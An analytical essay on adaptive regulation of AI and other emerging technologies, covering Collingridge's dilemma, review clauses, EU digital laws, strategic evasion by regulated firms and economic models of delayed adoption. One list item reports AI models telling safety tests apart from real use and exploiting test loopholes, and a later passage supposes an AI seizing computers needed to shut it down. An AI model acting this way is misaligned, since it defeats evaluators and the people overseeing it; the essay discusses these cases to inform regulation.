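# Adaptive regulation of AI and other fast-moving technologies when those regulated respond strategically

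## The problem and its terms

Adaptive regulation is regulation that a government writes expecting to revise it as evidence comes in. It seems well suited to new technologies such as gene editing, drones and artificial intelligence (AI), because regulators know little at the start about what a technology will do and learn most of it after people have begun to use it. But the firms and governments under a rule learn too. They change their products, location or paperwork in response, sometimes in ways that bring the harm back in a form the rule does not cover. Lawyers, economists, engineers and AI researchers disagree about what a regulator should do then, partly because some words have nearly opposite meanings in different fields.

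### Too early to know, too late to change

The standard statement of the difficulty is Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires somebody to know that they exist or are coming while it is still possible to change the technology, and that this is seldom the case. In the early stages control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the consequences to justify it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

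Collingridge's own example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Those effects are now easily identified, but undoing them is very hard.

Collingridge argued that technologies become harder to control over time because they come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts more weight on political resistance from the growing group of people with an interest in a technology's survival. The article also describes a mechanism that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters found in fisheries. When nobody knows how large a catch the stock can bear, political pressure leads to optimistic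 assumptions, and the fleet overfishes despite laws meant to stop it. Here ignorance both delays control and helps its opponents resist it.

Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, so he argued that society should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake comes to light quickly, does little damage in the meantime and costs little to reverse. Genus and Stirling explain that this favours keeping several technical options open and building many small units rather than a few huge ones that tie up capital. Adaptive regulation applies the same idea to the rules that govern a technology.

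Croy makes the good objection that correctability costs money, and somebody must decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be any to monitor. If we really know nothing about a technology's consequences early on, we have no more reason to choose the correctable path than any other. Croy responds that this ignorance is not total and that some technologies are more predictable than others. The electric car was also a new technology in 1990, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

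*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews a record that supports him. Most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over four decades involved technologies that did their damage through known flows of material or energy, even when the technologies were new. A regulator who understands soot can deal with a new source of it. Strong control can also make up for weak knowledge, as in civil aviation, where a limited number of competent organisations run the system and build precaution into equipment and routine. Regulators have struggled where the mechanism of harm was previously unknown, as with the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. They have also struggled where the risk depends mostly on how people choose to use the technology, and where a single name covers a shifting collection of capabilities. The article puts AI in this last group, along with synthetic biology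 and nanotechnology.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The second risk extends Collingridge's worry about entrenched technologies to rules, which become entrenched as officials build careers on them and firms build compliance departments around them. An early rule is therefore less risky if it is easy to change.

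### The pacing problem

A separate complaint, which lawyers call the pacing problem, is that law changes more slowly than technology. Gary Marchant, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), describes how gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts leave some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful rules. Andrew Askland's introduction to the volume containing that chapter, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), gives privacy as an example. Rules on information technology often address the technology as it exists at one moment, and practices then change until the wording no longer fits them.

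The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma are easily confused, but they have different remedies. Faster procedures help with the pacing problem, which even a regulator with perfect foresight would face if every amendment took six years. They don't reduce the ignorance behind Collingridge's dilemma, because a legislature that could act overnight would still not know what to enact in a technology's early years.

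Not everyone accepts that the gap is a problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, calls the belief that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking "often wrong", and argues that the greater danger is the one law poses to the future. The history of car pollution gives this view some support. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the outcome as a rough success because control did catch up. It adds that this judgement holds only if nature can withstand the delay without sudden or irreversible collapse. We can therefore learn little from the length of the lag unless we also know how much of the harm done during it can be repaired.

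### Prevention, coping and adaptive regulation

Prevention means measures that make a harm less likely or remove its source, such as a ban on a toxic chemical. Coping means measures that reduce the damage once a hazard exists or a harm has occurred, such as a hospital's stock of antidotes.

The line between them can blur. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the path to harm from the development of an AI capability, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and then the wider impact. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write fraudulent emails, each tailored to one employee of an arms manufacturer. The model's developer might have trained it to refuse such requests, or restricted who could use it. Both steps are prevention because they act on the capability or its spread.

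The manufacturer can also keep its staff's names and contact details out of reach (Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance), train employees to recognise the emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals (remedy). Measures that do not act on the source of the hazard count as coping. Training is one of them, since it leaves the model as capable and as available as before, though it looks like prevention to the manufacturer because it makes a break-in less likely.

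Whatever its rules require, adaptive regulation provides for revising them in one of two ways. In planned adaptive regulation, the regulator must return to the rule, for instance at a fixed review date, and decide again what it should be. In intrinsic adaptive regulation, the rule adjusts by a formula set in advance. A proposal in Harvard's JOLT Digest is close to the intrinsic kind. Legislators would pass laws now, and different provisions would take effect depending on what AI turns out to do.

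"Adaptation" and "adaptive" mean different things. A sea wall is adaptation in the climate sense, even if the law behind it never changes. A fuel-economy standard with a review every four years is adaptive, though it doesn't help people the exhaust has already harmed. Rowell and Wiener (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, recommend both adaptive regulation and, for some risks, adaptation in the sense of coping. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, uses "adaptation" in a third sense, for the manoeuvres of those regulated, so "coping" is the clearer word for the climate sense.

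"Mitigation" is an even more confusing term. In climate policy it means cutting emissions, which is prevention, and Rowell and Wiener follow that usage. Nuclear engineers distinguish it from prevention and use it to mean limiting an accident's consequences after the reactor core is damaged, which is coping. AI companies use it for almost any safeguard they add to a model or its surroundings, such as refusal training or an output filter, and most of these are prevention. "Mitigation has failed" could therefore mean that prevention failed in one industry and that coping failed in another.

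### Rule, response, revision

Suppose a regulator worried about drones falling on people requires owners to register every drone above 250 grams. Makers respond with a model that weighs 249 grams. People still get hurt, but now often by unregistered drones, and the regulator gets its data from the register. Accidents with registered drones fall, so the rule seems to be working. Eventually the regulator learns from hospital records that unregistered drones are injuring people, and it lowers the threshold to 150 grams. The makers have now seen the threshold change, so they respond somewhat differently. They may design for the next revision, rush to sell old stock before the new threshold takes effect, or pay for a campaign against the change.

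In general, the regulator sets a rule, actors respond, harm and data follow, the regulator revises the rule, and actors respond again. The actors' response shapes the data, so the regulator learns about a world that the rule has already changed. From the second round on, actors respond to the regulator's habits as well as to the text of the rule.

A strategic response is a change of behaviour that a regulated actor makes because of a rule, or because it expects one. Many reactions that make a rule less effective fall outside this definition. For example, people drive more when their cars are more efficient, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates can undo up to a third of the fuel savings. These drivers are responding to the fact that each mile costs less, and may never have heard of the fuel-efficiency rule.

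Much strategic response is perfectly legal. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study what legal scholars call "avoision": conduct that keeps to the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and pays. Their subject is the European Union's AI Act, and the figures they cite show why a firm would choose this over plain disobedience. Compliance may add as much as 17 per cent to the cost of developing an affected system, while fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. A firm in that position has good reason to shrink its duties and equally good reason not to break them. Yew and colleagues concede that they found little documented avoision of the Act so far, so they lean on precedents from other fields, two of which appear below. The main kinds of strategic response are these:

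- Staying just inside the line. Chrysler, in Yew and colleagues' telling, designed a car of 2001 so that it counted as a light truck and met less burdensome environmental rules.
- Restructuring. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get similar crops outside the rules. Where the risk stays much the same, as critics say it did here, this is regulatory arbitrage.
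- Relocating. A developer whose home country makes safeguards compulsory releases its model from one that does not.
- Acting before a rule bites. A landowner who expects a rare bird to receive legal protection fells the trees first.
- Corrupting the measurement. AI models have become more likely to distinguish a safety test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, as Bengio and colleagues report, so that a dangerous capability could pass unnoticed.
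- Lobbying and backlash. The EU came under pressure from the United States to change its AI Act, and European civil society groups campaigned against giving way, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recounts.

The AI models in this list fit the definition badly. No law binds a model, and a model can behave differently when tested even if nobody at the company wanted it to. The list still includes them because the damage to the regulator's knowledge is the same whether or not anyone intended the behavior.

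Paz concludes from such responses that compliance can rise while harm moves to places where fewer people are watching. That possibility is hard to dispute, but Paz argues from the general theory of complex systems, and a regulator cannot use that theory to estimate how much of the harm moves. The amount matters because a rule that displaces a tenth of the harm and removes the rest is still a very good rule.

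### Four positions

There are roughly four views on what to do. Rowell and Wiener would make revisable rules the default and add preparation for harm wherever regulated parties are likely to react. Others put prevention first and would restrict a technology before there is evidence of harm, because they think some harms are too large or too permanent to learn from. A third group relies on resilience, society's capacity to absorb damage and recover, and would restrict the technology itself as little as possible. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, is close to this view and favours informal and experimental "soft law" over formal rules. The fourth view is that regulators should choose simple rules and commit to keeping them, because people have more reason to lobby or manoeuvre for changes when they expect the rules to change.

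These positions overlap, and their supporters borrow from one another. Bernardi and colleagues, for instance, want far more effort to go into coping with AI but present it as a complement to controls on the technology. The camps disagree mostly about facts. One question is whether firms find ways round a rule faster than regulators can close them, in which case revising the rules will not keep up. Another is how firms behave when they can predict the next revision, since they might invest early to meet it or hide how well they could perform for fear of a stricter standard. People also disagree about whether preparing for harm weakens the will to prevent it. All four camps need a view on whether regulators can learn enough from accidents and evasions while the damage is still small enough for a society to survive and repair.

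## The case for revisable rules combined with preparation for harm

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, Rowell and Wiener treat both a new technology and its regulation as bundles of risks and opportunities, since a rule can cause harm as well as reduce it. A regulator with complete information could weigh the two once and write a lasting rule. Rowell and Wiener argue that four features of emerging technologies make this difficult: regulators start with little information, the technology keeps changing, its extreme outcomes may be very large, and people may react to the rules.

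Lack of information and constant change are separate problems for regulators. A new drug's side effects are unknown at first but stay the same, so one thorough retrospective review may be enough to settle the rule. A language model's abilities change with each release, so what a regulator learned about last year's model may be wrong for this year's. Rowell and Wiener recommend adaptive regulation as the default for both problems. Retrospective review lets regulators use new information, and periodic review lets them update the rule as the technology changes.

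They want regulators who are concerned about an extreme outcome to begin by stating which one they mean. They then suggest scenario planning, in which officials work through imagined futures so that an outcome nobody has seen becomes easier to picture. Both steps apply to extreme benefits too. A ban on some kind of gene editing might prevent a dreadful pathogen and also a cure, and officials who have imagined only the pathogen will not consider the lost cure.

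Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, concedes that learning from experience is a poor strategy for disasters that could end civilisation, because they are too rare for regulators to learn from and waiting for one would be too destructive. He thinks the case for precaution is strongest for these risks, provided somebody checks that the precaution does not make another catastrophe more likely. For regional or local disasters, he thinks a mixture of prevention and learning can still work.

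Finally, Rowell and Wiener call a risk "reactive" where the technology or its operators may respond to regulation, for instance by circumvention or backlash. For such risks they recommend coping alongside prevention, because a preventive rule depends on the behavior of the people it regulates and becomes less effective as they find ways round it. Coping measures can still work when that happens. For example, a hospital's stock of antidotes is just as effective if the poisoner used a loophole to get the poison.

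According to Wiener, the costs of revision include repeatedly collecting data, analysing it and making decisions, as well as instability for people who invested on the basis of the old rule. He therefore recommends planned revision where conditions are likely to change a lot or an important uncertainty is likely to be resolved, which would exclude rules such as the minimum width of a fire door.

He also argues that people fight harder over a decision when it looks like the only chance to deal with a problem. A rule that will be reviewed in five years should give the losers less reason to block it. That could matter in the United States, where, according to *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, agencies need so much information before they can regulate that they put off acting while a young industry consolidates and gains political power. But a provisional rule generally has to meet the same legal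 standard as a permanent one, so revisability will shorten this delay only if Congress or the courts accept less evidence for rules with a review date.

Economics offers some formal support for adaptive rules. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. They show that no policy has a better worst-case result, across possible learning processes, than an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the technology may grow per unit of time. This is attractive because regulators seldom know how fast anyone is learning about a new technology. They would still have to measure the technology's growth and be able to stop it.

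### Review dates and formulas

Bennear and Wiener's *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies* gives a real example of each kind of adaptive regulation, planned, which uses reviews, and intrinsic, which uses a formula.

Their example of the planned kind is the US national air quality standards, which limit the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each standard every five years. It added this requirement as a last-minute detail in 1977, when the two chambers reconciled their bills. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, describe how a review runs. EPA's research staff summarise the science on how the pollutant affects people. A committee of outside scientists, working at some distance from the office that runs pollution control, then checks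 the summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new standard to the head of the agency only after this check. This order is meant to keep political pressure away from the science.

The reviews have changed which particles EPA regulates as well as the numerical limits. EPA's early standard for particles in the air covered their total amount, because officials were worried about visible black smoke. When studies linked illness more strongly to smaller particles, EPA changed the standard to cover those under 10 micrometres across, and later set limits for those under 2.5. Congress also funded ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. The government estimated that Clean Air Act rules produced about three-quarters of the benefits of all US regulation, and one analyst attributed 90 per cent of those benefits to the control of particles. If both figures are right, particle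 rules produced about two-thirds of the total, though McCray and colleagues warn that such calculations are very uncertain.

Bennear and Wiener point to the permit reserve in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), the carbon market of the north-eastern US states, as an example of the intrinsic kind. Power plants there must hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and the states limit the number of permits. If the auction price reaches a level set in advance, a limited number of extra permits go on sale from the reserve without an official having to decide. The EU's carbon market also has a reserve, but it responds to the number of unused permits instead of the price.

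Bennear and Wiener see a trade-off between the speed of a revision and its breadth. RGGI's reserve responds at the same auction where the price gets too high, but it can only put more permits on sale. It would work the same way even if the states were regulating the wrong gas. The particle reviews showed that EPA was regulating the wrong thing, or at least measuring it badly, but they took many years. Hybrid regulation, such as a permit reserve whose trigger price is reviewed every few years, falls between the two in both speed and breadth.

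Bennear and Wiener propose a short decision tree for choosing among these types. If the net benefits of a rule are unlikely to change considerably, an ordinary fixed rule will do. If they are likely to change, the regulator should ask whether it has enough data now to set the thresholds a formula needs. If it doesn't, it will have to come back and decide later, which means planned regulation. The choice also depends on the politics of change. A formula could be better where every new decision would set off a fight, while planned reviews could be better where a legislature would never agree to have rules changed by formula.

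Regulators can also revise a licence in stages. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Center, describes how the European Medicines Agency has tried this with drugs. A drug goes first to the patients with most to gain, and their results help the agency decide who else should have it. Bennear and Wiener give the example of driverless cars. The case for staged licensing is that waiting also leads to deaths. If the cars already kill fewer people than average drivers do, every year spent perfecting them before release adds deaths.

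### How rarely governments go back

Bennear and Wiener (2021) observe in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of old rules, but progress has been slow. They partly blame a mismatch between what governments want from reviews and the institutions that carry them out. An agency may want to remove obsolete rules, improve existing ones or learn how to write better ones, and an arrangement that suits one of these purposes may not suit the others.

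McCray and colleagues tried to find out how often planned revision happens. They collected 32 federal initiatives described as ways of revising existing rules, partly from a report to the American Bar Association and partly by asking officials and administrative lawyers. To count as planned adaptation, a programme needed a prior commitment to re-examine the rule from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review. Five programmes met both conditions: air quality standards, aircraft safety certification, the monitoring of drugs already on sale, and the separate standards for human and animal nutrition that the National Academy of Sciences reviews.

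McCray and colleagues dropped over half of the 32 programmes because they could not confirm that the programmes had happened or because the changes involved were minor. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that any agency had kept one. Some of the remaining programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence about the rules' effects, while others gathered the evidence but didn't change any rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

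The search was informal and dates from 2010, and the researchers expected more cases to turn up. But they looked among programmes with a reputation for reviewing rules, so five out of 32 is probably higher than the share across the government as a whole.

Even the air quality programme, which McCray and colleagues regard as the most developed of the five, ran late. EPA missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. The researchers are not very concerned about the delays, because the science may need longer than five years. That is a reasonable defence for particles, whose effects on the lungs do not change between reviews, but it would be a bad one for a technology that changes every few months.

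At the conference that IRGC reported, Kenneth Oye, one of the survey's authors, gave some reasons for the reluctance. Established firms have done well under the existing rules and would rather keep them, and they suspect that revisions will only make rules stricter. Regulators don't want to reopen a standard they fought hard to get or cast doubt on its original justification. The air quality reviews should reassure the firms a little, since EPA relaxed some standards and tightened others.

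Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University gave the same conference an example of a rule that nobody had revisited. Regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because engineers were unsure how strong a casting was. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. Morgan also recommended that regulators appoint a "red team" to look for ways of gaming a rule before it comes into force, while it is still easy to correct.

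A regulator may also lack the evidence to learn from a rule if the rule starts everywhere on the same day, because nobody is left outside it for comparison. *Learning from Regulatory Experience*, advice to US agencies from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), therefore treats variation as the key to learning. An agency can compare places, periods or firms under different versions of a rule, and it can write new rules to allow such comparisons later.

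### Eight European laws

The European Union has put review clauses into most of its recent technology laws, so they make a more up-to-date test than the American survey. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, judges eight laws on the digital economy, all from 2022 to 2024, against 14 criteria. He groups the criteria into four dimensions:

- Monitoring: whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, and whether the data reach them in real time and in a form that a machine can process.
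- Triggering: whether the law defines measures that should prompt a revision, whether it fixes dates for reviews, and whether those reviews are compulsory.
- Adaptation: how much of the law officials can change, in which direction, and whether they need new legislation to do it.
- Institutional learning: who may start a revision, whether anyone has the job of proposing improvements, and whether officials must consult outsiders and assess the impact of a change first.

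The laws do well on scheduled reviews and badly on most of the things that would alert officials between reviews.

| Mechanism | Where Schrepel finds it |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for review | Nearly all eight, typically every three to five years |
| Duty to monitor effects | Most, but not the Data Governance Act |
| Review open to any part of the law | Six of the eight |
| Something close to real-time data from firms | Digital Services Act only |
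| Machine-readable reporting as a core duty | Digital Services Act only |
| Developed indicators to guide revision | AI Act and Chips Act only |
| Bodies whose job includes proposing changes | AI Act only |
| Power for anyone except the European Commission to start a formal revision | None |

The AI Act does best on institutional learning. Its advisory board can recommend amendments, and the Commission, the EU's executive, must reassess the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices every year. The Chips Act has a detailed list of indicators, such as the amount of venture capital that small semiconductor firms receive. Officials must report these figures annually, but nobody has to reconsider the law if a figure reaches a particular level. In Bennear and Wiener's terms, the EU has written planned regulation with very little intrinsic regulation.

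Schrepel would let member states with at least 35 per cent of the EU's population petition for a review. He would also have regulators review technical annexes every year, operating rules every three years and the core of each law every five years. Each review would have to produce either a proposed change or reasons for leaving the law alone. Emergency clauses would cover events too urgent to wait for a review.

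His complaint about the Commission's monopoly is only partly fair to the drafters of these laws. The EU treaties reserve nearly all legislative proposals to the Commission, so the drafters could have let others demand a review but could not have let them propose the new law.

A larger difficulty is that Schrepel scores what the laws provide for, and most of them are too new to show whether officials will carry out those provisions. The six American promises that McCray and colleagues could not confirm had been kept would have scored well on fixed review dates. Some of the triggers Schrepel wants would also rely on figures the firms report. He suggests easing the burden on small firms once their compliance costs pass a set share of revenue, which would give them a reason to report high costs.

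Better data would still miss some effects of regulation. Schrepel points out that regulators can measure what firms spend on compliance but cannot observe the companies that a rule deterred people from founding. He suggests comparing countries with stricter and looser rules, and asking investors which projects they abandoned, though he accepts that the evidence will stay incomplete.

### Legal certainty

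A more basic objection from lawyers is that people need to know what the law is. A firm deciding whether to build a factory wants to know what rules will apply to it, and a government that can rewrite its rules at will can use them arbitrarily. Schrepel replies that EU case law entitles people to know exactly what their obligations are, which is different from a right to have them stay the same. If a law sets out when reviews happen, which measurements prompt them and what procedure follows, firms can at least predict how it will change.

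He compares this with certain junctions in Amsterdam, where sensors detect waiting cyclists and the lights turn green sooner. Accidents are no more common there than at junctions with fixed timing, and many cyclists don't know the lights respond to them.

I don't think the comparison helps him much. A cyclist only needs to know whether the light is red now, but an investor needs to know what the rule will be in ten years. A published review date shows her only when the rule might change. Nobody in 1980 could have looked up what EPA would decide about fine particles. A formula is much more useful to her. The owner of a power plant in the RGGI states, for example, can look up the price at which extra permits become available and plan around it. The objection is therefore strongest against planned reviews, which are also the only kind of revision broad enough to reveal that a rule has the wrong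 target.

Schrepel's better argument is that fixed rules don't give firms much certainty either. When a rule goes out of date, firms have to guess whether the authorities will still enforce it, and they may learn of a change in policy by being prosecuted rather than through an orderly revision. The EU's AI Act nearly had this problem. Its drafters had to redesign it before adoption because general-purpose models did not fit its categories.

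Firms can also avoid some of the uncertainty by following the research that will feed into the next review. IRGC suggests involving them in government-sponsored studies of emerging risks so that the decision surprises them less, though the studies would need protection from the firms' influence. Small firms, which often have no legal department to keep up with revisions, would need longer transition periods or exemptions, as Schrepel proposes.

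### What coping adds when firms evade

Review dates and formulas still leave the harm that gets past a rule before anyone revises it. An invented example shows when it pays to add coping to prevention. Suppose a chemical plant has a 10 per cent chance of a gas leak, and a leak would do damage worth 1,000. The expected cost of a policy is:

expected cost = spending + probability of a leak × loss from a leak

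With no policy, this comes to 0.10 × 1,000 = 100. Prevention, such as a rule requiring better valves, costs 20 and halves the probability, for a total of 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 70. Coping, such as sirens, gas masks and a well-stocked hospital, costs 20 and halves the loss, for a total of 20 + 0.10 × 500 = 70. Doing both costs 40, for a total of 40 + 0.05 × 500 = 65. This is the lowest total, but only by 5, because each measure reduces the expected loss that the other can halve.

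Now suppose the owner fits the better valves only where inspectors look, so the rule lowers the probability to 0.075 instead of 0.05. Prevention alone then costs 95 and both together cost 77.5, while coping alone still costs 70.

Suppose further that the owner runs the plant harder because the town has sirens and masks, and that this moral hazard raises the probability of a leak by half wherever coping is in place. Coping alone now costs 20 + 0.15 × 500 = 95, and both together cost 40 + 0.1125 × 500 = 96.25.

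| Policy | No evasion | Evasion | Evasion and moral hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prevention alone | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| Coping alone | 70 | 70 | 95 |
| Both | 65 | 77.5 | 96.25 |

Evasion raises the value of adding coping to prevention from 5 to 17.5, as one would expect if Rowell and Wiener are right about reactive risks, because the town has more use for its masks when more leaks get past the rule. But evasion also makes prevention not worth its cost. Coping alone is now the cheapest policy, and a town that already has its sirens and masks would spend 20 on valves to save 12.5. The example therefore supports more coping, but not combining it with prevention.

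The answer depends on the size of the loss. Suppose a leak would do damage worth 2,000, with the same evasion and no moral hazard. Prevention alone then costs 170, coping alone costs 120, and both together cost 115, so the valves are again worth their price even though the owner is still cheating.

Moral hazard can cancel the benefit of coping. With a loss of 1,000, adding coping to prevention is no longer worthwhile once it raises the probability of a leak by about 47 per cent. With a loss of 2,000, the threshold is about 73 per cent, so coping can remain worthwhile despite more recklessness when more is at stake. That holds only if coping still halves the loss, which is much more plausible for a gas leak than for a pandemic.

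## The case for preventing harm before learning from it

Revising a rule after a harm helps only if people can still act on what they learned from it. People who put prevention first think this may not be true of some technologies. A regulator can learn from a pesticide that wipes out a bird species, but banning it afterward will not bring the species back. A harm might also leave people unable to respond, which would make a rule with a review date no better than a permanent one. This would happen if an AI system took control of the computers people needed to shut it down.

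In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to one version of the precautionary principle, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Matthew Wansley, in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, finds that supporters hold the principle for different reasons. Some think it is wrong to weigh human lives against money, while others think natural systems are too complex to predict, or that some disasters are too large to risk. He is not surprised that they cannot agree on what the principle requires in a given case. Economists have a narrower, quantitative argument for holding back.

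### What the option to wait is worth

A government that has not yet allowed a technology can still allow it later, when it knows more, but it cannot undo permanent damage the technology has done. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value". In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, which Wansley quotes, Cass Sunstein concluded that environmental policymakers should "invest resources to preserve flexibility for the future".

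Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful. If it is, the harm shows up in the first period of use and does damage worth 100, and the government then withdraws the technology. Deploying it now has an expected benefit of 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 and expected damage of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so its net expected value is −2.

Now suppose that research will settle by the start of the second period whether the technology is harmful, even if nobody uses it in the meantime. Waiting for the answer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. By waiting, the government gives up a benefit of 10 in the first period and avoids an expected damage of 20.

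| Damage if harmful | Deploy now | Wait, and research gives the answer | Wait, and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 60 | 6 | 8 | 0 (never deploy) |
| 100 | −2 | 8 | 0 (never deploy) |

If the damage is only 20, deploying now and withdrawing the technology if it proves harmful is clearly better. Option value changes the decision in the middle row, where waiting is worth 8 and deploying now is worth 6. An ordinary cost-benefit test would still approve deployment, because it compares deployment only with doing nothing, which is worth 0. With these figures, the test gives the wrong answer whenever the damage is between 50 and 90.

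The last column is a problem for the prevention-first view. If only use reveals whether the technology is harmful, the government learns nothing by waiting. With damage of 100, deploying is worth −2, so the government would never deploy and would give up a technology that is probably harmless.

A small trial can sometimes make early use worthwhile. If the government allows a tenth of the normal use in the first period, and both the benefit and the damage shrink in proportion, the trial brings 1 − 2 = −1. The knowledge it yields is worth 8 in the second period, for a total of 7. But some harms don't shrink with the scale of use. One escaped pathogen may be enough to start a pandemic. If the trial can do the full damage of 100, it is worth 1 − 20 + 8 = −11, which is worse than deploying everywhere at once.

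### Adopting a technology slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. Each sector in the model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that causes a disaster at some unknown date, after which every sector using it suffers damage. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might find it impossible to give up language models even after learning that the models harmed education. The damage also grows with the technology's quality, because a better language model, for example, can produce more convincing disinformation.

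People in the model learn about the flaw simply by watching time pass. If there is a disaster to come, it has a fixed chance λ of arriving each year, so every quiet year is good news. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming at all. By Bayes's rule, for as long as nothing happens,

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to occur. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent.

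A planner who counts everybody's losses switches a sector to the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (discounted loss from being stuck)

where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The right-hand side shrinks as μ falls. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and admits the others as she becomes more confident. Optimal adoption is gradual and, under conditions that Acemoglu and Lensman consider reasonable, convex, meaning that it starts slowly and accelerates.

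Their illustration assumes that the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, half the sectors get stuck, and yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. By their formula, the first sector then switches after about 18 years, and fewer than a third have switched by year 30.

If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology spreads more slowly because its damage would grow faster too, and because a short delay takes away little of the total value when the eventual benefits are so large. The first sector switches after about 9 years, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. The planner becomes more hesitant only later.

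Private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to adopt it when it should be among the last.

A tax set separately for each sector could correct both mistakes, but the regulator would need to know a great deal about the damage in each. A single tax on all sectors delays the switch everywhere without changing the order in which sectors make it. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors does change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some such ban is always better than no regulation, as long as firms in every sector ignore part of the damage. A ban cannot generally achieve the best outcome, because firms in the permitted sectors still switch when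 it suits them. Combining the ban with a single tax generally works better than either alone.

The case for delay in this model depends entirely on the assumption that regulators learn about the risk as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mainly for simplicity, and accept that early use may speed up learning or increase the risk. They also say that faster adoption could be best if regulators can prevent misuse. So the 40 and 60 years illustrate a mechanism and aren't advice on a timetable. Banning a technology in certain sectors also wouldn't prevent accidents in the laboratory that develops it, before any sector has adopted it.

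### Acting before the industry is entrenched

Wansley argues that delay can be politically irreversible even where the physical damage is reversible. An American agency that wants to regulate must answer the public's comments on its proposal, estimate costs and benefits, and defend its reasoning in court. Firms can flood the agency with comments, knowing that a judge may fault it for ignoring some of them. While the agency gathers evidence, start-ups hire lobbyists and form a trade association. The big tobacco companies, which might once have wanted a ban on electronic cigarettes, launched their own brands or bought start-ups that made them.

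Public habits become entrenched too. Wansley asks what would have happened if mobile phones had turned out to cause cancer, which the evidence does not show. In 1990 the United States had about five million subscribers and could probably have restricted phones. Today the public would resist restrictions even if phone companies did not lobby against them. He is more cautious about treating public habits as a reason to act early, because a later majority that likes a technology has a fair claim to decide for itself.

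He proposes letting agencies act temporarily on less evidence. An agency would first have to show that a technology plausibly creates a significant risk. It would not need even one study that found harm, but its theory of harm would have to be consistent with the existing science. Fears about fluoride in drinking water would fail this test. The agency could then organise randomised experiments and, if necessary, suspend use of the technology outside them. When the experiments ended, it would have to propose an ordinary rule or lift the suspension. Courts would check that the experiments and any suspension stayed limited in time and scope.

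The moratorium stops people in the control group from using the technology elsewhere, since that would spoil the experiment, and it keeps the industry small while the experiment runs. It could even protect a good technology from a public backlash. If an early crash caused by one careless company had turned the public against passenger flight, governments might have restricted it for decades.

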